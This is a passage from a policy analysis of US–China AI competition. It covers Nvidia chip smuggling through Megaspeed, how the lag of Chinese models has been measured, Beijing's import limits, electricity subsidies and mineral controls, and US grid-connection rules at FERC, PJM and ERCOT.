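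Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. But *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Malaysian trade records show the company importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements, but that would not obviously cover a delivery of this size. Also in November, Nvidia told Bloomberg that the American government had said it did not need to cut Megaspeed off, which is hard to reconcile with a ban already in force.

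None of this proves that any chips went to China. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it found. Nvidia also told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they held no Megaspeed hardware. If the missing chips are in storage, Epoch AI's total for known allegations falls from 282,000 to about 171,000. Either way, Megaspeed was still receiving new chips more than a year after the investigation began, so enforcement did little to slow it during that time.

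### Who bears the cost of evasion

Chinese developers pay more for smuggled chips, perhaps one and a half to two times the server maker's price, according to Epoch AI. For many purposes, the alternatives are still worse. Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000, and Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT.

| Chip | Price | Speed per dollar (billion operations a second) | Memory speed per dollar (megabytes a second) |
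|---|---|---|---|
| B300 bought legally | $40,000 | 340 | 200 |
| B300 at twice the price | $80,000 | 170 | 100 |
| Ascend 950DT | $20,000 | 100 | 200 |

Even at double the price, the smuggled B300 gives 70 percent more processing power per dollar than the Huawei chip. A Chinese company that obeys the American rules is therefore at a disadvantage in training models compared with one that evades them, and Nvidia's software advantage probably makes the difference larger. The Huawei chip is better value for work that depends on memory speed, which includes much of the work of answering users.

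The risk of evading export controls falls mostly on the people who move the chips. Investigators usually discover a scheme after many deliveries have arrived, and the laboratories that receive the hardware are beyond the reach of American courts. Intermediaries within the courts' reach can lose everything. Megaspeed's largest landlord has dropped it as a tenant, although no court has found that Megaspeed did anything wrong.

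The government's efforts to catch violators also burden companies that obey the rules. Fortune (2026) describes corporate compliance programmes as the intended "cure-all" for a growing list of smuggling cases, which leaves much of the detection to sellers. Nvidia had to inspect sites and count chips in Malaysia. Since November, data-centre companies in five countries have needed licences because the Commerce Department thinks other firms there may divert chips.

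A buyer's location in the United States does not guarantee that chips will be used there either. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Chinese ownership alone does not make such a deal illegal. If the government responds with more checks on every buyer, however, most of the burden will again fall on companies that never intended to evade the rules.

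Export controls therefore slow evaders, mainly by raising their costs and making supplies unreliable, but they do more to slow Chinese firms that comply. The claim that government measures mainly hold back those who do not comply is much more accurate for restricted foreign rivals than for firms that break the rules.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. American companies have made every record-setting model since 2023, and Chinese models have matched them after seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

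Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in November 2025, was close to the average lag for Chinese models. It scored 145, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 three months earlier. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the 5-point difference is worth about four months. Adding the three months between the releases puts Kimi K2 Thinking roughly seven months behind.

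American companies were still ahead in late 2026. Epoch AI reported in its November brief that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. A model seven months behind the usual trend would have scored about 166 that month. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the models whose weights anyone can download, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), but American models held the top places overall. The leading American labs have stronger unreleased models, so a comparison of public models probably understates the gap.

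The seven-month lag of Chinese models is much shorter than the lag in hardware. Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years, and its largest data centre was about 27 months behind the American record. The index measures only how good a developer's best model is. A developer with few chips may match a rival's model but still be unable to serve as many users or run as many experiments.

The seven-month lag does not measure how much export controls slowed Chinese developers. Epoch AI's series begins in 2023, after the first controls on AI chips, so it cannot show whether the gap widened when the controls took effect. If Chinese developers would have been four months behind without the controls, the controls account for three of the seven months. If Chinese developers would have been level, the controls account for all seven, and if they would have been ahead, for more than seven. Some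 of the gap may also come from American developers moving faster because they received chips that China did not.

### Rival explanations for the lag

A lack of compute is the most obvious explanation, and the training figures in Epoch AI's data support it up to a point.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 21 × 10^24 | 126 |
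| DeepSeek-V3 (updated) | China | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 137 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 66 × 10^24 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute for GPT-5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2 Thinking, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. A sixteenfold disadvantage is four halvings, so on its own it should put a developer about 32 months behind. Moonshot was only about seven months behind, so something else offset most of its disadvantage.

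Chinese engineers do not seem to be worse than American ones at using compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking scored higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with almost the same amount of training compute. The comparison is not entirely fair, because OpenAI built its model to be small and cheap to run, but it does not suggest that Chinese laboratories trail because of poor methods.

Chinese AI companies may have less compute because they have less money. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. With so much less revenue, they would probably buy fewer chips even if they could buy them freely. This explanation may well hold for start-ups such as Moonshot, but it is less convincing for the large Chinese internet companies, since Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January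 2026. At $27,000 each, those chips would cost $54 billion, and they would provide more compute than all of China owned at the time. Buyers sometimes order more than they expect to receive, but even half that amount would have added substantially to China's compute. Low revenue may also be partly a result of the export controls, because a company short of chips can't serve as many paying customers.

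Distillation helps explain why the lag is so short. A developer distils a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger one's answers, and so benefits in part from the other company's compute without paying for it. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

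Sources disagree on how much distillation helps Chinese developers. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), quotes an unnamed American official who considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A developer can't distil a model before getting access to it, so distillation alone would keep a follower some months behind. If distillation matters as much as the official believes, the lag should grow when American companies release their best models later or to fewer customers. Nobody has yet published a good test of this.

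The remaining explanation is more efficient methods. DeepSeek trained its updated V3 with about a sixth of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years earlier, and V3 was a much better model. Part of that gain came from methods that were already public, and American laboratories can also adopt the improvements DeepSeek publishes. Efficiency therefore closes the gap only if Chinese methods are better than American ones.

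Export controls probably do little to stop Chinese researchers from finding such methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute researchers had needed to develop each of 36 improvements in language model training, all of them used in DeepSeek-V3 or Meta's Llama 3. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them. Chinese laboratories have thousands of times that many chips, so most of the 36 were within their reach. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

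The study counts improvements without weighing how much each one helped, and published papers often leave out failed experiments. Barnett also found that the compute used for the more demanding improvements doubled every year, so future ones may be harder to find with few chips. And a laboratory that discovers a method on eight chips needs many thousands to build a frontier model with it. DeepSeek had this problem when it tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI's study of Huawei, the company sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a single training run and went back to Nvidia.

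## How China uses import rules, cheap power and mineral controls

While DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, the Chinese government was trying to move developers towards Chinese chips. It limits purchases of American chips that Washington allows to be sold to China, offers cheaper electricity to data centres that use Chinese chips, and licenses exports of minerals that foreign chipmakers need. The import limits have clearly raised Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market, but it is much less clear that they have raised output, and they have hurt Chinese AI developers.

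### Limits on chips that Washington allows

Beijing has published few of its import limits, so most of the evidence comes from news reports that cite unnamed people.

The first target was Nvidia's H20. In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's main economic planning agency was advising companies to equip new data centres only with chips that met an energy-efficiency standard. The H20 did not meet it, though regulators were not enforcing it strictly. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and draws up to 400 watts, which is 0.37 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with about 1.4 trillion for the H100. Nvidia had slowed the H20 to satisfy the American export thresholds but had not cut its power use by nearly as much, so the American rule helped make the chip fail the Chinese one. The H200 is about as efficient as the H100, so energy efficiency is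 a poor reason to exclude it.

That summer, regulators also questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged firms from buying the chip. Nvidia denied the allegations. In November 2025 Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that large Chinese orders "never materialized", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). She blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

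Reuters reported the same month that the government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The guidance could affect much of the industry, because most Chinese data centres have received some state money. Reuters could not establish whether it applied nationwide.

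The H200 has had a similar reception since the American government began allowing its sale. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the think tank CSIS, describes official encouragement to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and a reported plan to cap imports. AsiaOne, citing The Information, reported that by July 2026 Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and the officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference (running trained models).

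Several large internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each. Hundreds of thousands more are reportedly in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

### Why Nvidia stopped selling

On 17 November 2026, Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced a halt in the company's shipments to China. The halt covered all licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in China in the latest quarter, only about 2 percent of its reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion.

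Kress gave no reason, and there are several plausible ones:

- Beijing was already refusing most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that it would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.
- Jensen Huang, who had negotiated the H200 arrangement with Trump, had resigned the week before. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* links the scrutiny of Nvidia's Chinese sales to reports about his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy.
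- The Commerce Department had issued its rule on remote access the previous day. Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security and export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).
- Nvidia had other customers. Kress pointed to a backlog of orders for its newer Vera Rubin chips.

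Chinese policy alone could explain the halt. If buyers had 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong and expected permission to import fewer than 200,000, they had little reason to order more. But Beijing had been limiting imports for months, and Nvidia had still sold $2.4 billion of chips in the latest quarter. So the restrictions explain why sales were small better than they explain why sales stopped that week.

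Nvidia also had a good reason to avoid annoying Washington. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule could cost the company $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue in 2027, while sales to China at the latest quarter's pace would have been worth about $10 billion a year. Nvidia may have considered licences for South-East Asia more important than the H200 trade, though nobody at the company has said so. Chinese policy was probably a necessary cause of the halt, since a large and open Chinese market would have been much harder to abandon, but we don't know whether it was the deciding cause.

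### Market share, supply and quality

CSIS cites a projection by TrendForce, a market-research firm, that Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI chip market would rise to 50 percent in 2026. Estimates of the compute China added that year provide a rough check. The table shows the Chinese share under two estimates of Chinese production, a higher one based on Epoch AI's figures and a lower one from the Institute for Progress. Both rows count 90,000 licensed Nvidia chips, and the last column assumes as much smuggling as in 2025.

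| Estimate of Chinese production | Chinese share, no smuggling | Chinese share, 480,000 H100-equivalents smuggled |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 92% | 66% |
| 250,000 H100-equivalents | 74% | 30% |

TrendForce's 50 percent lies within this range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any plausible figure. The share would also be different if measured by revenue or number of chips, because Chinese chips are slower and cheaper.

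Keeping out foreign chips raises the domestic share of China's new compute without adding any Chinese chips, and it leaves China with less compute. Under the higher production estimate and with no smuggling, admitting the 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong would cut the Chinese share of compute added in 2026 from 92 to 61 percent but increase the total added by half.

Chinese chipmakers could still benefit if the excluded sales let them produce more. Huawei cannot increase production much at present because it is limited by memory supply rather than demand. Smaller designers may gain more. CSIS reports that Alibaba has delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips and that at least nine Chinese companies have passed 10,000 shipments or orders. Alibaba's chip is supposedly comparable to the H20. If that includes processing speed, 100,000 of them provide only about 15,000 H100-equivalents,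 which is less than a week's construction at Abilene in the second half of 2026.

AsiaOne reports that Chinese chips have yet to match some of the H200's capabilities, which are particularly useful for training. Officials seem to agree, since they allowed the H200 for training and asked companies to use Chinese chips for inference. Experience with real customers should help Chinese designers fix their software, but that benefit would take years to measure.

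Chipmaking equipment is a better example of a favoured industry making progress. According to CSIS, Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, and to 40 percent for machines that etch circuits or deposit thin films. Many American toolmakers were still selling more to China each year, although less than they would have without Chinese efforts to replace them. The Chinese companies were therefore growing in an expanding market as well as replacing suppliers that had left.

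CSIS gives American export controls much of the credit for making China's support for domestic chips more effective. China had spent an estimated $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014, yet Chinese-made chips met only about 30 percent of domestic demand in 2025, against a target of 70 percent. Customers preferred foreign products until they feared losing access to them. This explanation is plausible, but the two governments' policies overlapped too much to separate their effects. CSIS also notes that China's chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022, but this is weak evidence that the controls worked because the main rule came only in October of that year.

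### The cost to Chinese developers

Prices are the clearest sign that the import limits hurt Chinese AI developers. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $100,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, while Nvidia had reportedly offered the chips to Chinese buyers for $27,000 each. Higher prices for memory and other parts may explain some of the increase. But with 600,000 H200s stored just across the border, Beijing's refusal to admit them must explain much of it.

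Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American rules still bar from China, cost more than 20 million yuan. If each server holds eight chips, smugglers now charge far more than the one and a half to two times the normal price that Epoch AI estimated earlier.

Developers have seldom criticised the import limits in public, and Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent did not comment on the chips in Hong Kong. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had complained to regulators about the higher cost of running Chinese chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. The US and Chinese governments were both partly responsible for the shortage he described.

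Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion. The cards are weaker than the H200 and comply with American export rules. The size of the orders suggests that the companies are not satisfied with the supply of Chinese chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad, but it does not explain what those signs are.

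The burden falls mainly on Chinese companies that follow their government's guidance. Small quantities of H200s have entered through intermediaries, so developers willing to buy that way can avoid some of the delay at extra cost. The Chinese government has slowed compliant domestic developers to help domestic suppliers.

### What cheap electricity can offset

Local governments have tried to reduce this burden. According to the Financial Times, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia increased subsidies that cut some large data centres' electricity bills by up to half, but only if they used Chinese chips. The newspaper's sources said that Chinese chips needed 30 to 50 percent more electricity than the H20 to produce the same amount of model output. The subsidy can more than cover that difference:

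relative electricity cost = relative electricity use × (1 − discount)

At the high end, the cost is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so a data centre with Chinese chips pays 25 percent less for electricity than one doing the same work on H20s at full price. It would break even with a discount of a third.

The result is less favourable against Nvidia's better products. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 linked Ascend chips, used 2.3 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips. Even at half the electricity price, Huawei's system would cost 15 percent more to power for the same work.

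Electricity is also a small part of the total cost. Running one gigawatt of servers for a year takes 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost $876 million at an illustrative price of 10 cents each. A 50 percent discount would save $438 million. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, hardware that lasts five years costs about $6 billion a year. The discount equals about 7 percent of that annual hardware cost, and the percentage would be higher for cheaper Chinese hardware.

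Discounted electricity can make Chinese chips affordable to run, and ample power lets a developer make up for slow chips by using more of them. Huawei's system uses more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's to provide about 1.7 times the computing power. This approach works only if Huawei can make enough chips. As long as memory supply limits its production, electricity subsidies mostly affect which companies use its chips and what they pay.

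### Mineral controls and American chip policy

Unlike its import limits, China's mineral controls threaten foreign companies' supplies. China mines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and some chipmaking materials, and refines more than 90 percent of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

| Measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
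|---|---|---|
| Ban on exports to the United States, December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences, April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| Wider controls, October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology and some foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the new date for the first measure, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) gives the new date for the third. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that a separate ban on sales of dual-use goods to American military users stays in force.

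The October 2025 controls were the most direct threat to AI hardware. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence for certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. A $5,000 motor would reach that threshold with $5 of rare earths, but a $200 million chipmaking machine would need $200,000. The rule was therefore more likely to apply to spare parts than to complete machines.

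The ministry would review applications case by case if the goods were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or AI with potential military uses. According to Geopolitechs, these categories are almost identical to those in American controls on China. The clauses on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December 2025, but Beijing suspended them in November, so nobody knows how strictly it would have applied them.

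This threat appears to have led the US to suspend one rule, which extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. BIS introduced the rule in late September 2025, China announced its wider controls on 9 October, and a month later both governments suspended their measures under the same trade deal. Mariani, in *Export Controls Beyond Security*, attributes the American suspension to pressure over rare earths. The timing and the matching terms support this explanation, although the deal also covered tariffs and other disputes.

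The link between China's mineral controls and H200 sales is only an inference. Trump allowed the sales soon after the truce, but Huang's lobbying and the US government's 25 percent share of the sales are also possible reasons. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that chip controls were not a major topic when Trump and Xi met in May 2026. No public evidence shows that China offered minerals in return for H200s, and its later reluctance to import the chips makes such a bargain less likely.

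The mineral controls also did not prevent the American rule on remote access. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that both governments had formalised an extension of the truce by 9 November 2026. BIS issued the rule a week later, and China still extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban on 24 November. However, each Chinese extension lasts only two months, compared with a year for the original suspensions, so Beijing can soon reconsider. The legal framework also remains intact, as the law firm Pillsbury noted in *China Suspends Export Controls on Certain Critical Minerals and Related Items*.

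China still uses the export licensing rules that remain. In June 2026 its commerce ministry said it would deny ten American companies permits for dual-use goods, including rare earths and magnets (Sadden, 2026). Mariani writes that American users complain of slow licensing, even though US officials say Beijing is honouring the deal. Any resulting delay to AI hardware has been too small to show in Nvidia's sales, which more than doubled in the year to October 2026. However, the harshest controls were suspended for nearly all of that time.

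## Access to the power grid

Chinese local governments use cheap electricity to steer data centres towards Chinese chips. In the United States, governments affect AI developers more through the wait for a grid connection than through the price of electricity. Federal and state regulators changed many connection rules in 2026, mostly to shorten that wait, but the changes are too recent to have had a visible effect on finished data centres.

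### From application to first power

A developer first applies to the local utility, which owns the power lines near the site. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra demand. In much of the country, a regional grid operator then checks the effect on the wider network. The largest operator, PJM, covers 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and serves the cluster of data centres in Northern Virginia.

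The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes how the grid operator PJM handles requests for grid access. Some requests join a queue that also includes new power plants. PJM studies them in groups, in three phases, and applicants decide after each phase whether to continue. A data centre can avoid this queue if a utility that already buys transmission service adds the site to the demand it serves. FERC found that PJM's rules contained no study procedure designed for very large customers.

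If the studies show that the network needs new lines or transformers, a data centre that wants full service usually has to wait until the utility builds them. These upgrades help explain why waits in Northern Virginia have reached seven years.

Who pays for the upgrades depends on how the request arrived. A customer in PJM's queue pays the whole cost of the smallest upgrade it needs, minus any benefits the upgrade brings. If a utility identifies the need in its own local planning, all customers in its area share the cost. PJM spreads the cost of larger regional projects more widely.

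Buckeye Power, an Ohio electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in and around Northern Virginia, mostly from data centres, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. That is about $1.2 billion per gigawatt, or 4 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the hardware cost of a one-gigawatt site. Developers could afford to pay this themselves, but it is a large bill for households to share. *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's June order did not address who should pay for upgrades.

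| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Rules for studying and pricing interstate transmission | FERC |
| Regional studies, capacity auctions and emergency instructions | Grid operators, under rules that FERC approves |
| Local studies and construction of power lines | Utilities |
| Retail prices, who may sell power to a data centre, and where it may be built | States and local governments |
| Most of the above in Texas | The state's utility commission and its grid operator, ERCOT |

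In a shortage, PJM first calls on customers it pays to reduce their demand. It then has power plants run at maximum output and lowers the voltage, and only as a last resort orders utilities to cut customers off. States and utilities largely decide which customers lose power. Until recently, data centres received no special treatment in this sequence.

### FERC's large-load proceeding

On 23 October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting customers that need more than 20 MW to the grid. FERC asked for comments on whether customers willing to cut their use in a shortage should get faster connection studies, perhaps within 60 days, and whether large customers should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need.

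In June 2026, FERC sent separate orders to six regional grid operators instead of writing a national rule. The orders told the operators to defend their existing rules or propose better ones. FERC suggested that the new rules should cover customers of 50 MW or more and described 60 to 90 days as a timely study period. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) explains that separate orders carry less risk of litigation than a single rule. According to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026), the orders gave the Trump administration less than it had asked for.

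The operators filed their proposals on 16 November 2026. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM proposed to study large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review. That is at least four times as long as the studies FERC had in mind, although one combined review might replace several separate ones. Other parties have 30 days to respond, so FERC is unlikely to rule before mid-December.

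The most promising change so far is interruptible service. In June 2026 FERC let the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, offer this service to large customers for up to seven years while they wait for upgrades or new supply. They get whatever power is available, and the operator can interrupt their service when the grid is short. FERC has also ordered PJM to offer a similar interim service to data centres that share a connection with a power plant. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* expects the PJM service to get these data centres power sooner.

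A data centre that agrees to shut down for up to 100 hours a year loses at most about four days of computing time, or 1 percent. If it can open six months earlier in return, it gains far more computing time than it loses. Batteries or backup generators could keep it running for some of those hours, but batteries can't replace a grid connection because they need a source of power to charge them.

A government can therefore help a developer get ahead by giving it an earlier connection date, provided the developer has chips ready. This helps the developer more clearly than a tariff exemption does. But FERC approved these services too recently for project records to show how many months they save.

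### PJM's shortage of power plants

PJM is short of electricity, and faster studies do not create more. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year. According to *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, the July 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needs for reliable service. New plants and upgrades to old ones supplied only 525 MW. PJM had forecast that data centres would add 30 GW to its peak demand between 2024 and 2030, or about 5 GW a year. At that rate, the new supply would cover five or six weeks of growth.

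PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) would, in effect, have offered developers a connection in return for accepting less reliable power. New customers of 50 MW or more that had not brought enough generation of their own would have had to cut their use before other customers. PJM would also have stopped buying capacity for them from the 2029/30 auction.

FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on 9 October 2026. It said that the Federal Power Act leaves retail sales to the states (SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026) and that the plan appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). Earlier in the year, FERC denied a complaint that sought to establish PJM's authority to turn away large customers it could not serve reliably. RTO Insider reports that FERC preferred to deal with those issues in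 other proceedings. PJM therefore still has no settled way to make new data centres wait for new power plants.

PJM also planned a one-time "backstop" purchase of new power supplies and had meant to start taking offers on 30 September. According to Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, FERC only partly approved the plan because of concerns about who would pay. FERC suspended the purchase until 28 February 2027.

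The amount PJM needs to buy may since have fallen sharply. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) cites analysts at Jefferies who think the purchase could be as small as 630 MW, down from 6,800 MW, because utilities have lowered their forecasts of large new customers. The original target may have included many data centres that nobody was going to build. Some developers may also have taken their projects elsewhere because of the wait, in which case the shortage partly caused the lower forecasts.

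The federal government has other ways to increase supply. FERC approved a fast track for up to ten large power-plant projects a year in PJM (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves PJM's Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track*, 2026). The Energy Department can also issue emergency orders that keep old plants running. In May 2025 it used them to stop the closure of the Campbell coal plant in Michigan and two units at Eddystone in Pennsylvania, and it has since renewed both orders several times. The Eddystone units can produce 760 MW, about a ninth of PJM's shortfall. Such orders can keep a shortage from getting worse, but they don't connect data centres to the grid.

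In July 2025 the department also chose four federal sites for AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. These sites make it easier for developers to find land, but a data centre there still needs a power plant or a grid connection.

### Texas

Most of Texas has its own grid, and FERC has little authority over it, so the Texas legislature could require large customers to accept power cuts when PJM could not. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, requires large non-critical customers to accept cuts when the operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), has to cut off power to protect the grid. According to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, this applies only to customers that connected after 31 December 2025. Once ERCOT has used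 nearly every other option, it can also have a utility order large customers to switch to their backup generators. Utility Dive reports that a separate voluntary programme lets customers of 75 MW or more reduce their demand.

The law is also meant to remove speculative projects from the queue. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for a study and disclose whether they are considering similar projects elsewhere in Texas that might replace the one being studied. The fee is trivial for a 75 MW data centre with more than $2 billion of hardware. A proposed state rule would be much more expensive for developers who drop out. Under the version in Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*, the utility would keep 80 percent of a withdrawn project's remaining security deposit after covering its own costs. If a developer put up $50 million and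 the utility spent $10 million, the developer would get back $8 million.

Many of the requests in the queue are certainly speculative. Compute Law Blog, not a very authoritative source, puts the queue at about 226 GW in October 2025, of which only around 4 GW was drawing power. More than half of the requests lacked the information ERCOT needed to begin a review. By June 2026 ERCOT was tracking more than 438 GW, nearly 90 percent of it for data centres, according to Utility Dive. That is about five times the Texas grid's peak demand in 2023. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the hardware for those data centres would cost nearly $12 trillion, so developers can't be planning to build most of them.

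A queue this full of doubtful projects makes serious ones wait longer, because each study depends on assumptions about the projects ahead of it. Texas is therefore replacing individual studies with group studies for projects of 75 MW or more. The first group, "Batch Zero", includes only requests that meet certain tests of maturity and commitment. ERCOT expected to tell applicants in August 2026 how it had classified their projects. Applications for the next group open in summer 2027, according to the San Antonio Express-News (2026). A developer that missed Batch Zero may therefore lose a year before its study begins.

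ERCOT's framework also has one route for large customers that accept power cuts when local lines are full, and another for those that build their own generation. A site with no grid connection generally falls outside the process. On-site gas turbines, such as Abilene's, can be ready much sooner than the slowest grid connections, although they need air permits.

### Is power the binding input?

People disagree about whether electricity limits how much American developers can build or only makes building somewhat more expensive. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported the first view in November 2025, when he said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked power and finished buildings. *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) reports that PJM made a similar point at a FERC conference in October 2026, and describes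 power plants and transmission lines lagging behind demand from data centres.

The argument for the other view is based on cost. The table adds PJM's capacity charges to the hardware and electricity costs given earlier for 1 GW of servers. The electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour is somewhat higher than the average American industrial customer paid in 2025. The capacity charge would normally be part of the electricity bill.

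| Yearly cost of a 1 GW site | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chips and other hardware | $6.0 billion |
| Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $876 million |
| Capacity charge at PJM's 2026 auction price, $325 per MW-day | $119 million |
| Capacity charge at the backstop's price cap, $555 per MW-day | $203 million |

Electricity costs about 15 percent as much as the hardware, not counting cooling. Even a rise in PJM's capacity price to the backstop cap would increase the site's yearly costs by only about 1 percent. A high electricity price is therefore unlikely to stop a developer that can afford the chips.

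Delay costs far more than high electricity prices. Hardware worth $30 billion that lasts five years loses about $500 million in value for each month it sits idle. Paying double for electricity for a year would cost an extra $876 million, which is less than the value lost in two idle months. This explains why developers pay for gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. The calculation assumes that the chips have already arrived and can't be moved to another site. The second assumption is less likely to hold for a company with many data centres.

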